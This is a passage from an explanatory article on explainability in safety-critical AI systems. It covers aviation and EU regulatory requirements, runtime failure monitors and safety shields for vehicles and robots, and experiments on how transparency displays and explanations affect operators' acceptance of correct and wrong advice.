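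However, a reassuring explanation can't replace any of the 30,000 tests, because nobody knows how much it should lower our estimate of the probability of failure. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues also showed that explanations often fail to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. Explanations are therefore much better reasons to doubt a system than to approve it. For example, the counterfactuals for the woman on pure oxygen don't prove that the network is unsafe, but they are a reason to test it on more patients who need a lot of oxygen. The results of those tests would be strong evidence either way.

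### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists 19 objectives for explainability in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The table shows what a company seeking approval should provide.

| Who receives it | What they receive | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators | Explanations of the model or its individual outputs, depending on what each group needs | 1–3 |
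| Monitoring functions within the system | A measure of confidence in each output, and checks that inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits | 4–7 |
| Safety staff and investigators | Recorded data | 8–9 |
| Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and other end users | Clear, relevant and valid explanations, with more detail on request | 10–17 |
| The same end users | Training on how to respond to the monitors, and information about unsafe conditions in time to act | 18–19 |

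Under Objective 12, an explanation is relevant only if the recipient can use it to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. A company could test this by including some wrong decisions and seeing whether pilots notice them. Objective 17, which requires explanations to be valid, comes closest to requiring faithfulness. EASA makes detailed suggestions about timing and level of detail, but it doesn't suggest a way to meet Objective 17.

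Whether end users need explanations depends on the system's role. EASA doesn't ask for special explanations from a display that helps pilots see other aircraft, but it does when a system recommends a diversion or shares a task with the crew. A fully autonomous system has no end user to receive an explanation. EASA expects engineers, authorities and investigators to need explanations at every level of automation.

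Meeting these objectives doesn't allow a company to use AI in a more critical role. EASA first requires learning assurance, which is evidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. It considers explainability impractical without this. For supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, EASA initially won't accept AI on aircraft at the two highest assurance levels, which cover the most serious failures. It also rules out lowering the assurance level of items within the AI component. The concept paper recognises that companies may not always be able to open the "black box" enough to meet its objectives, and may then need other measures to address the remaining risk.

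A similar principle applies to AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) states that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. The tool does need qualification if a safety-related activity relies on its outputs without such verification. Because the exemption depends on an independent check, an explanation produced by the tool itself probably wouldn't be enough.

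The concept paper is guidance that EASA is still developing. The proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with nobody present. A separate proposal from November 2025 would turn the general principles into detailed specifications. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation rules.

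### What the EU AI Act asks for, and from whom

EASA wrote the November 2025 proposal in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

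Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Neither article requires a particular explanation method or sets a minimum level of faithfulness. A hospital could receive a feature ranking with every prediction and still lack what its staff need to reject a bad prediction.

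The EU AI Act counts the information required by Article 13 as a way of managing risk, but Article 9 ranks it behind design and control measures, much as ISO does for machinery. A provider therefore can't substitute an explanation for a practical safeguard.

These articles don't apply directly to every dangerous machine. The Act as adopted in 2024 divides product laws into two lists. The first list included machinery, lifts and medical devices. For these products, the high-risk requirements apply directly if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The second list included cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment. For these, legislators must take the requirements into account when they write rules for each sector, which is why EASA is preparing its own specifications. The Act separately covers AI safety components in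 road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act and the main aviation safety regulation. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), the adopted Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as electricity supply, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Legislators can move a product law from one list to the other, so manufacturers of robots and medical devices need to check the amended lists before they plan for Articles 13 and 14.

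### Road vehicles, industry and nuclear plants

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument for the AI system. Explanations can be part of the evidence given to an assessor, but each must support a particular claim, as in the ventilator case. Providing them does not count as a fixed amount of risk reduction.

Functional safety more generally concerns systems that have to work correctly to keep people safe. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It discusses transparency and explainability among the properties of AI that matter for safety, but it offers only guidance and does not require explanations. A separate specification, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers ways to evaluate explanations and their role in testing a system. Its intended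 readers include developers, auditors and regulators.

Nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI in 2024, but developers still have to satisfy each country's existing safety rules. In its Safety Assessment Principles, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation prefers passive safety measures, which need no control system or human action, to automatic ones, and automatic ones to those an operator has to start. An explanation that helps an operator decide to shut down a reactor is therefore part of a less favoured kind of protection than automatic shutdown.

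## Explanations used by automatic monitors and shields

Assessors approve a system based on past tests, but on the road it may meet conditions that none of the tests covered. A runtime monitor can respond to such conditions using explanations that no person reads. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) includes a machine-readable format among the possible forms of an explanation. In practice, the monitor needs a number, a limit to compare it with, and an action to take when the number exceeds the limit.

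Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a simple monitor for traffic signs. Engineers compute a saliency map for each type of sign in advance. On the road, the monitor computes a new map by covering parts of the image in turn, and measures how much it differs from the stored maps. If the network reports a stop sign but the map looks nothing like the usual one for stop signs, the label is suspect.

### From a saliency map to an alarm

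Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, applied a similar idea to steering. They monitored DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that turns the view from a front camera into a steering angle. Their monitor, ThirdEye, has four steps:

1. **Map.** SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 20 noisy copies of the camera image. The researchers call the result an attention map.
2. **Score.** The monitor reduces the map to one number. In one of the two best versions, the number describes how much the map has changed since the previous image, because rapid changes may mean that the network is unsure. The monitor keeps the highest score in each second.
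3. **Threshold.** The researchers record scores while the car drives normally in sunny weather, fit a statistical curve (a Gamma distribution) to them, and set the limit at the 95th percentile. About 5% of normal seconds should exceed it.
4. **Alarm.** If the score exceeds the limit, the monitor warns the driving system or a human driver.

The formula for the score in the second step is:

$$\text{score}_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\big(h_t(p)-h_{t-1}(p)\big)$$

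Here *h*ₜ(*p*) and *h*ₜ₋₁(*p*) are the values at point *p* in the current and previous maps, and *N* is the number of points.

This score discards most of the explanation. If the bright area moved from the lane markings to the sky without changing the overall brightness, the increases and decreases would cancel out and the score would be zero, although an engineer would find the change alarming. (The published scores are all positive, so the software may drop the minus signs.) But the monitor can work as long as the score tends to rise before failures, so doubts about whether saliency maps are faithful matter less here than they do for an assessor.

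Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in a driving simulator on 349 failures in which the car left the track. About a third happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, conditions the network had not been trained on. The rest happened in sunshine with networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by training them on wrong labels. ThirdEye raised an alarm before 99% of the failures, and 44% of its alarms were correct. For SelfOracle, an older monitor, the figures were 86% and 31%.

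ThirdEye still detected 98% of failures three seconds in advance. At the simulated car's speed of 30 mph, that is about 40 metres of warning. But the experiment only counted alarms and didn't test whether the car or a driver could have used them to stay on the track.

### Do other signals work better?

Monitors can also use signals other than explanations. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unlike those in the training data. Other monitors measure uncertainty by checking how much several predictions for the same image differ.

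*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared these approaches on 265 failures from the same simulations. Tonella and Stocco had also worked on ThirdEye, so they had no obvious reason to want it to do badly.

| Monitor | Signal | Failures detected | Alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThirdEye | Change in the attention map | 88% | 24% |
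| SelfOracle | Reconstruction error | 79% | 60% |
| MC-Dropout | Disagreement between 32 runs of one network with random parts switched off | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | Disagreement between five separately trained networks | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | Disagreement between 50 separately trained networks | 94% | 96% |

Both ensembles detected more failures than ThirdEye and had far fewer false alarms. Grewal and colleagues also found ThirdEye 105 times slower than the ensembles, because it has to compute a map for every image. This took about a quarter of a second per image on their computer.

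Each monitor ran at the threshold that worked best for it, which allowed false alarms in 5% of normal driving for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and 0.1% for the ensembles. With a stricter limit, ThirdEye would have raised fewer false alarms but presumably missed too many failures.

ThirdEye was better than the averages suggest at detecting failures caused by a damaged network. It detected 95% of them, compared with 57% for SelfOracle. The damaged networks were driving in ordinary sunshine, so a monitor that checks only the camera image would find little unusual. In severe weather, the two detected about the same share of failures, but 72% of SelfOracle's alarms were correct, compared with only 19% of ThirdEye's. In the original experiment, ThirdEye had beaten SelfOracle in bad weather. The retest used different thresholds and time windows, so such rankings depend a lot on the settings.

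Saliency maps contain useful information about failures. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a second network predicted steering errors better from saliency maps than from camera images. But ensembles seem to provide better information with less computation.

Many newer monitors use other signals. *ReAP* (2026) lists several such monitors for robots, including FIPER (2025), which combines measures of how unfamiliar the scene is and how uncertain the robot's next action is. ReAP predicts the result of an action and assesses the risk before the robot moves. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the messages passing between the parts of Apollo, Baidu's driving system.

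*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier study of two ways to monitor a network's internal activity. One monitor detected new kinds of scene by measuring how unusual the activity was, but another, trained on the network's past errors, was better at predicting further errors. This makes sense because a network can handle some unfamiliar scenes well and fail in familiar ones.

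*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead makes the monitor itself readable. The monitor uses learned fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, to identify when the perception software is unreliable. Engineers can read the rules during design, and the car can apply the same rules on the road.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

If 5% of normal seconds exceed the limit, a monitor will raise 180 false alarms an hour. At 0.1%, it will still raise three or four an hour. The share of correct alarms would be much lower on real roads than in these tests, because the test drives contained many failures. If a car had one failure in 1,000 hours of driving, a monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate would raise about 3,600 false alarms for every failure.

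*BATON* (2026) suggests how many events a monitor might miss if its false alarms are kept to a tolerable rate. It tests how well models predict, from recordings of real driving, that a driver is about to take over from an automated system. At one false alarm an hour, the best model caught only 28% of takeovers. Its median warning time was three seconds, the longest the test allowed. Predicting a driver's actions is a different task from predicting a network's failures, but a monitor that misses most events would be inadequate for either.

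The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. Slowing down slightly usually does little harm, while emergency braking on a motorway can cause a crash. If the alarm goes to a person and is often false, that person may also learn to ignore it.

Missed failures are harder to deal with, particularly when the monitor has the same blind spot as the system it monitors. ThirdEye, SelfOracle and the ensembles all learn what is normal from the driving network's usual conditions or training data, so they may not notice a mistake the network makes routinely. Suppose every person pushing a handcart had been labelled as a stationary object in the training pictures for the car that braked late. There would then be nothing unusual to trigger the monitors' alarms. An autoencoder trained on those pictures would reconstruct the scene well, five networks trained on those labels would probably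 agree on the wrong answer, and the saliency map would look the way it always did for handcarts.

The ensembles' good results provide little evidence about blind spots that a monitor shares with the driving network. Grewal and colleagues built the ensembles from networks that drove reliably, but many of the failures came from damaged networks, so in those cases the monitor did not share the fault. A check that fails for different reasons, such as an independent emergency brake that uses lidar, protects better against shared blind spots.

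### Blocking an action before it happens

A monitor's alarm is useful only if something responds to it, whereas a shield itself prevents a system from taking an action that is too risky. Researchers developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, because a system that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous. At each step, the shield gives the system a list of permitted actions to choose from.

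To build a shield, engineers need a safety rule, such as "never collide", and a world model that gives the possible situations, the available actions and the probability of each result. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the risk of taking action *a* in situation *s* as:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

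*P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the action leads to situation *s*′, and *h* is the number of future steps the calculation covers. The last term is the probability of breaking the rule from *s*′ within the remaining steps, even if the system always takes the safest action from then on. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a limit the user sets. This gives four types of situation.

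| Situation | Meaning | Permitted actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Every action is within the limit | All |
| Critical | Only some actions are within the limit | Those within the limit |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds the limit, but nothing has gone wrong yet | The least risky one |
| Unsafe | The system has already broken the rule | None |

### Explaining why the shield blocked it

The result is usually a large table of situations and permitted actions, which is hard to check by reading. Rieder and colleagues therefore produce three small trees that explain it in stages. In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed.

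- The first tree classifies the situation. It is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
- The second tree covers the permitted actions. The obstacle is less than 5 metres away, so the car may only brake.
- The third tree gives example cases of what could happen. If the car keeps its speed, it will reach position 5, and from there it will hit the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes.

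The third tree can also justify a decision based on probability. In the simple game Frozen Lake, a character crosses a grid of ice with holes in it and has a 5% chance of slipping in the wrong direction at each move. The researchers set the risk limit at 7.5%. When the shield blocked a move north, the tree showed routes into a hole whose probabilities added up to 8%.

Rieder and colleagues generated Frozen Lake grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 and found that their trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield's table. The trees were larger when the holes were close together. The researchers also built shields for a car on a motorway and for an aircraft that must stay near the centreline as it taxis. The table below shows the number of entries in each shield and the number of nodes (branching points and endpoints) in each tree.

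| Environment | Shield | One tree for everything | First tree | Second tree (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing aircraft, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

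Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree of any kind. Splitting the explanation into stages helps most when the car can change speed, but even then the averages can be misleading. With two lanes and variable speed, one second-stage tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. A person who needs that tree gets 90 nodes in total, not many fewer than the 113 in the single tree, though either way they only have to follow one path.

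Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work, so nobody knows yet whether operators or engineers would understand these trees. Keeping the trees small also depends on people supplying useful quantities, such as the distance left before the car would break the safety rule if it accelerated. In the case with three lanes and variable speed, the researchers say another such quantity would make the first tree much smaller but would require more expert knowledge.

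The shield prevents the collision, and it would still block the same actions if engineers deleted all three trees. The trees are for people who check or maintain the shield. They have an advantage over saliency maps because the first tree exactly matches the shield's classification of every situation. But the trees don't explain why the learned system chose one permitted action over another.

### When the model of the world is wrong

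A shield's guarantee applies only to the world model that engineers used to build it. In the motorway experiments, the researchers allowed no risk of collision, but every action in the two-lane models works exactly as intended, whereas a real car can skid.

Suppose engineers built a shield for the car in the handcart example and assumed dry roads. At 50 km/h, the car can stop in about 14 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s², but on a wet road with half the grip it needs about 28 metres. If the man is 20 metres ahead on the wet road, the shield still lets the car keep its speed, although the car can no longer stop in time.

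The third tree would not reveal this mistake, because its example cases come from the same model. The first tree might, because it would show the distance at which the shield starts to restrict the car. An engineer could compare that distance with braking tests on wet roads, which would be much harder with a table of 232,216 entries. Allowing this kind of check is probably the best argument for making shields explainable.

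A shield also needs correct information about the current situation. If the car's sensors miss the man, the shield will classify the situation as safe and permit every action, however good its model of braking is.

### Designing the whole system around explanations

Kuznietsov and colleagues propose a framework, SafeX, that gives each part of an automated car (perception, planning and control) its own monitor. A central component collects the results, sends back safety warnings and answers users' questions. In one version, the parts are neural networks and the monitors are readable. For example, a decision tree checks the planner, and a concept bottleneck model checks whether the car has detected pedestrians correctly. The concept bottleneck model has to identify features that people can name before it gives its answer. In the other version, the parts themselves are readable. A readable part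 could also take over when a monitor reports behaviour it can't verify.

SafeX is only a concept so far, and none of the studies of readable monitors in Kuznietsov and colleagues' review tested them with users. The review compares a combination of several methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The combination would not protect against a weakness that all the methods share.

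*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) divides a robot's decisions into two layers. A program based on logical rules makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next. It is a belief-desire-intention agent, which uses its stored beliefs, long-term goals and current goals to choose from a set of plans. Machine learning handles only low-level tasks such as recognising objects. All the robot's information also goes to the high-level layer, where a component called the Explainer stores what it needs to answer questions.

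Their example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste. It has to visit a series of waypoints, keep a set distance from the steel drums and, if it can, avoid areas of high radiation. The first two questions in the table come from their paper, and the third is invented to show the limits of the explanations.

| Question | Layer | Available explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
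| Why did you go to waypoint C instead of B? | High | The sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B, and the robot must not hit obstacles |
| Why can't you go to waypoint X? | High | X is closer to a drum than the rules allow |
| Why did you think that shadow was an obstacle? | Low | The Explainer can show the camera image, but the rules don't explain what the network did with it |

To answer the second question, the Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, then reports what would stop the agent from following it. A nuclear inspector could use such dry runs to test safety rules before the robot enters the store. If the agent accepted an instruction to go to X, the inspector would have found a missing or faulty rule without putting a drum at risk. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, and they note that the agent would probably need changes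 to do dry runs.

Another advantage of the high-level layer is that engineers can verify it. For agents written in the Gwendolen language, a program can check every possible decision against a formal rule before the robot is used. But these proofs cover what the agent does given its beliefs, some of which come from the low-level layer. If the vision network mistakes a drum for open floor, the agent can follow every rule and still drive the robot into the drum.

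## Explanations shown to operators who must accept or reject advice

A shield blocks unsafe actions automatically, but many systems only advise and leave the decision to a person. A ship's officer may have to decide whether to make the turn that a collision-avoidance program recommends. A remote supervisor may have to approve an automated car's plan for driving around a stopped van. If the advice is wrong and no automatic safeguard catches the error, the operator is the last protection.

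Operators can accept wrong advice, which researchers call overreliance or misuse, or reject correct advice, which they call disuse. An explanation might reduce both errors by showing operators when to trust the advice. But it might also increase overreliance, because a detailed justification can make bad advice look well founded.

### Goals, reasoning and projected outcomes

Researchers who study operators usually call such explanations automation transparency, meaning a display of an automated system's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes. Many of their displays follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The table applies the model's three levels to the car's plan for passing the van.

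| Level | What the display shows | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Goals and proposed action | Drive around the stopped van |
| 2 | Reasoning | The van has not moved for 30 seconds, and the car has detected one cyclist and no oncoming traffic |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | Passing will take 6 seconds, with a 2% chance of having to stop halfway |

In most experiments each level includes the ones below it, so a high-transparency display contains all three.

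Suppose a man with a handcart is standing beside the van and the car has not detected him. The Level 1 display looks the same as it would on an empty road. At Level 2, the supervisor can notice that he is missing from the list of detected objects, but only if she sees him on the camera and compares the picture with the list. Level 3 could make things worse, because the car will leave him out of its forecast and predict a safe pass.

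### Measuring how well people use advice

The hit rate is the share of right advice that an operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator refuses. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of event apart, combines them into a measure of sensitivity:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(1-\text{correct rejection rate})$$

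The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The second term uses the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a sensitivity of 0. A companion measure, *c*, describes bias and is negative when the operator leans towards accepting advice.

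In an invented example, a new display raises the hit rate from 0.80 to 0.90, while the correct rejection rate stays at 0.60. Since *z*(0.80) is 0.84, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.40) is −0.25, sensitivity rises from about 1.10 to 1.53. This is a large improvement in sensitivity, but operators still accept 40% of the wrong advice. A different display that left the hit rate at 0.80 and raised the correct rejection rate to 0.76 would have almost the same sensitivity, 1.55, but operators would accept only 24% of the wrong advice.

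Which improvement matters more depends on the advice. If a program recommends turning away from another ship, rejecting good advice can cause a collision, so the hit rate is also a safety measure. If it recommends overtaking a van, rejecting good advice loses a few seconds, while accepting bad advice could kill somebody. A study that reports only sensitivity or overall accuracy doesn't show which mistakes the display prevented.

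### Choosing between two uninhabited vehicles

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 simulated missions each. On every mission, the student had up to 25 seconds to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The importance of these factors varied between missions, and route conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores on them.

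A program called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles, and it was right on 75% of missions. Students had been warned in training that it was only reasonably reliable. In 100 low-transparency missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. In the other 100, the display also showed which conditions the Recommender had counted, how it had adjusted each score and which vehicle it rated better on each factor.

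Students with the high-transparency display could catch the Recommender's mistakes by comparing the display with the map. Whenever the advice was wrong, the Recommender had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect, which appeared on the display as a missing symbol or a wrong number.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 |
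| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

In 100 missions, a typical student rejected good advice about 10 or 11 times with low transparency and 7 times with high transparency. The student accepted bad advice about 7 times at either level. The more transparent display therefore prevented around four mistakes per 100 missions, nearly all of them rejections of good advice.

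The students had also done 20 practice missions without the Recommender, in which they chose correctly about 83% of the time. When the Recommender later gave them wrong advice, they chose correctly only 73% of the time, even with high transparency. The advice may have led some students away from a correct answer they would have found alone. This comparison is rough, because the missions with wrong advice may have been harder than the practice ones.

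About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" confident (which they knew meant it was right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (60%). Students used this information, but it made no overall difference to accuracy. They refused 74% of wrong advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted slightly less of the right advice when it was only somewhat confident, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. High transparency did not reliably protect students against advice that was confident and wrong.

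Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it. When such advice is right 60% of the time, rejecting all of it would be a mistake.

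### More reliable advice

If operators learn that a system is usually right, they have less reason to check it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether transparency prevents this. Their 193 participants did 120 similar missions with a Recommender that was right on either 65% or 90% of them. Half the participants saw only its final scores for each vehicle, and the other half also saw how it had calculated them.

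A decision counted as a hit only if the participant accepted the right vehicle and correctly said whether the information behind the recommendation was accurate. This criterion is stricter than those in the other experiments, so the hit rates cannot be compared with theirs.

With the less detailed display, participants had a lower hit rate when the Recommender was less reliable. The detailed display removed this difference, which suggests that it helped people recognise good advice from the less reliable Recommender. It did not help them catch the mistakes of the 90% reliable Recommender, for which the correct rejection rate was 0.65 with the detailed display and 0.67 with the less detailed one. With the detailed display and the less reliable Recommender, the rate was 0.76.

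Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants looked less closely at the detailed display when the advice was usually right. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they can't tell whether participants ignored the information or looked at it without understanding it. Either would be a problem for dangerous machines, whose developers aim for far fewer mistakes than one in ten.

### Letting operators ask for more detail

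People might study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* with two experiments, one on 73 students and the other on 88. The advice was right 80% of the time. Each student did 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 in which they could choose between the two.

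Students chose high transparency on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared without delay. Thirty-three of the 161 students never chose it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. But they did not choose it significantly more often for missions labelled high-risk, where a wrong decision would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make their use of the advice more accurate than either fixed display did.

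These experiments also did not show a clear gain in sensitivity from the fixed high-transparency display. The first gave students six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, and it mixed the two displays, which may have made it harder to develop a routine for using either. The second removed both features. Sensitivity in its first block of missions was no different between students with high and low transparency, but by the last block it was better with high transparency, so students may need practice before the extra information helps them.

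The researchers then pooled these results with those of four earlier experiments on the same task. Across all six experiments, high transparency improved the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions and made the work feel easier. It did not improve the correct rejection rate, and it made people more inclined to agree with the advice.

### Ships on a collision course

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students steer a ship away from another in a simplified task. A program recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn. The students had learned a navigation rule that generally favours turning right to pass behind the other ship, but the program sometimes recommended a left turn because it predicted a safer or shorter route.

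In the first experiment, 72 students were told before they started that the program considered the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and the navigation rules. The program gave the right advice in 28 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. Students accepted 72% of its correct recommendations to turn left or right, compared with 66% in a 2020 study whose program did not take the rules into account. For left turns, which went against the rule, acceptance rose from 48% to 61%.

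This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to receive it, and the program itself had changed between the two studies. Their conclusions about safety also conflict. In discussing the first experiment, they report safer passing distances than in 2020, but in the general discussion they conclude that there was no improvement.

The students also accepted 68% of the wrong advice. Their sensitivity was about 0.1, which means they could barely tell right advice from wrong, though this estimate rests on only four wrong recommendations per student. An explanation of what a program considers in general can make people more willing to follow it without helping them judge a particular recommendation.

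In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw the program's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. The table compares this number with the program's record. The last column combines both groups of students.

| Encounter | Confidence displayed | Advice that was right | Advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

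The confidence display had no significant effect on how often students accepted advice, how far apart the ships passed or how much the students trusted the program. Students with the display accepted 61% of wrong advice, compared with 51% for students without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

One reason may be that the display exaggerated the risk in easy encounters and understated it in hard ones. A student who saw 78% and then 67% would probably not guess that the first recommendation was certain to be right and the second had a 40% chance of being wrong. Students also received a score after every encounter, so those without the display could learn that the advice was worse in hard encounters.

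### Why the results differ

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found an overall trend in favour of transparency. The trend depended on what people had to do.

| Operator's task | Number of studies | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Better decisions in most studies that measured them, with no added mental workload |
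| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance and awareness of the situation |
| Only watch | 6 | Unclear, partly because few of these studies measured performance |

In three of the studies of proposals, transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones. In the pooled vehicle experiments, it helped them accept correct proposals but not reject wrong ones. In a 2021 vehicle study by Bhaskara and others, people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice.

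Some of this disagreement probably comes from how easily people could see the mistakes. In the vehicle experiments, a green border marked the vehicle that the Recommender rated better on each factor, while a missing symbol meant that the Recommender had overlooked a condition. People could follow the borders at a glance, but they had to check the graph against the map to notice that a symbol was missing. A display can therefore make it easier to agree with a system than to find its mistakes.

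Where the information appears also matters. The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control room operators. When information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled, operators noticed more problems and responded to them faster. In another experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. These displays did not improve overall performance, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant, possibly because the displays drew their attention away from the plant.

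Most experiments also contain little wrong advice, so an individual experiment can easily miss a modest improvement. In the 2025 vehicle experiments, each student saw about ten wrong recommendations with each display, so a single decision changed that student's correct rejection rate by about ten percentage points. The pooled analysis is better evidence that any improvement in this task is small, but all six experiments used the same kind of task and mostly inexperienced people.

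Twelve of the 17 studies in the review also used people who were not experts in the task. van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because some studies did not report their results in enough detail. Trained operators may know where a system tends to fail and look there first, but they can also learn to stop checking a system that has been reliable.

The vehicle and ship experiments used simulated programs, and the Recommender's display showed exactly how it calculated its scores, including the mistakes. Operators working with a neural network usually have no such display. If a saliency map or written reason does not match what the network computed, an operator who checks it carefully may still miss the network's mistake.

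### When the advice or its explanation is wrong

Medical researchers have tested explanations from real neural networks. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to examine 80 chest X-rays each. For every X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The researchers selected the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. Participants saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

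Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with only written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both kinds of explanation, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only the saliency map.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, not whether it was faithful to the network. An explanation can describe a real shadow on the lung and still support the wrong diagnosis.

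| Suggestion | Explanation | Typical effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Mostly correct | Helps the clinician accept the suggestion |
| Right | Mostly incorrect | Can make the clinician doubt a good suggestion |
| Wrong | Mostly correct | Can persuade the clinician to accept a mistake |
| Wrong | Mostly incorrect | Can alert the clinician to the mistake |

When a wrong suggestion came with a relatively accurate written explanation, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. This makes sense because the system first chose a finding, then generated text from both the image and that finding. Because its training text came from radiologists' reports, which link findings to evidence in the image, the system had learned to justify whichever finding it had chosen.

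Participants ranked written explanations highest and saliency maps lowest. They also judged the system with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both systems' suggestions came from the same network. A hospital that chose a system based on which explanations its staff liked would probably have chosen the kind that led to the most overreliance.

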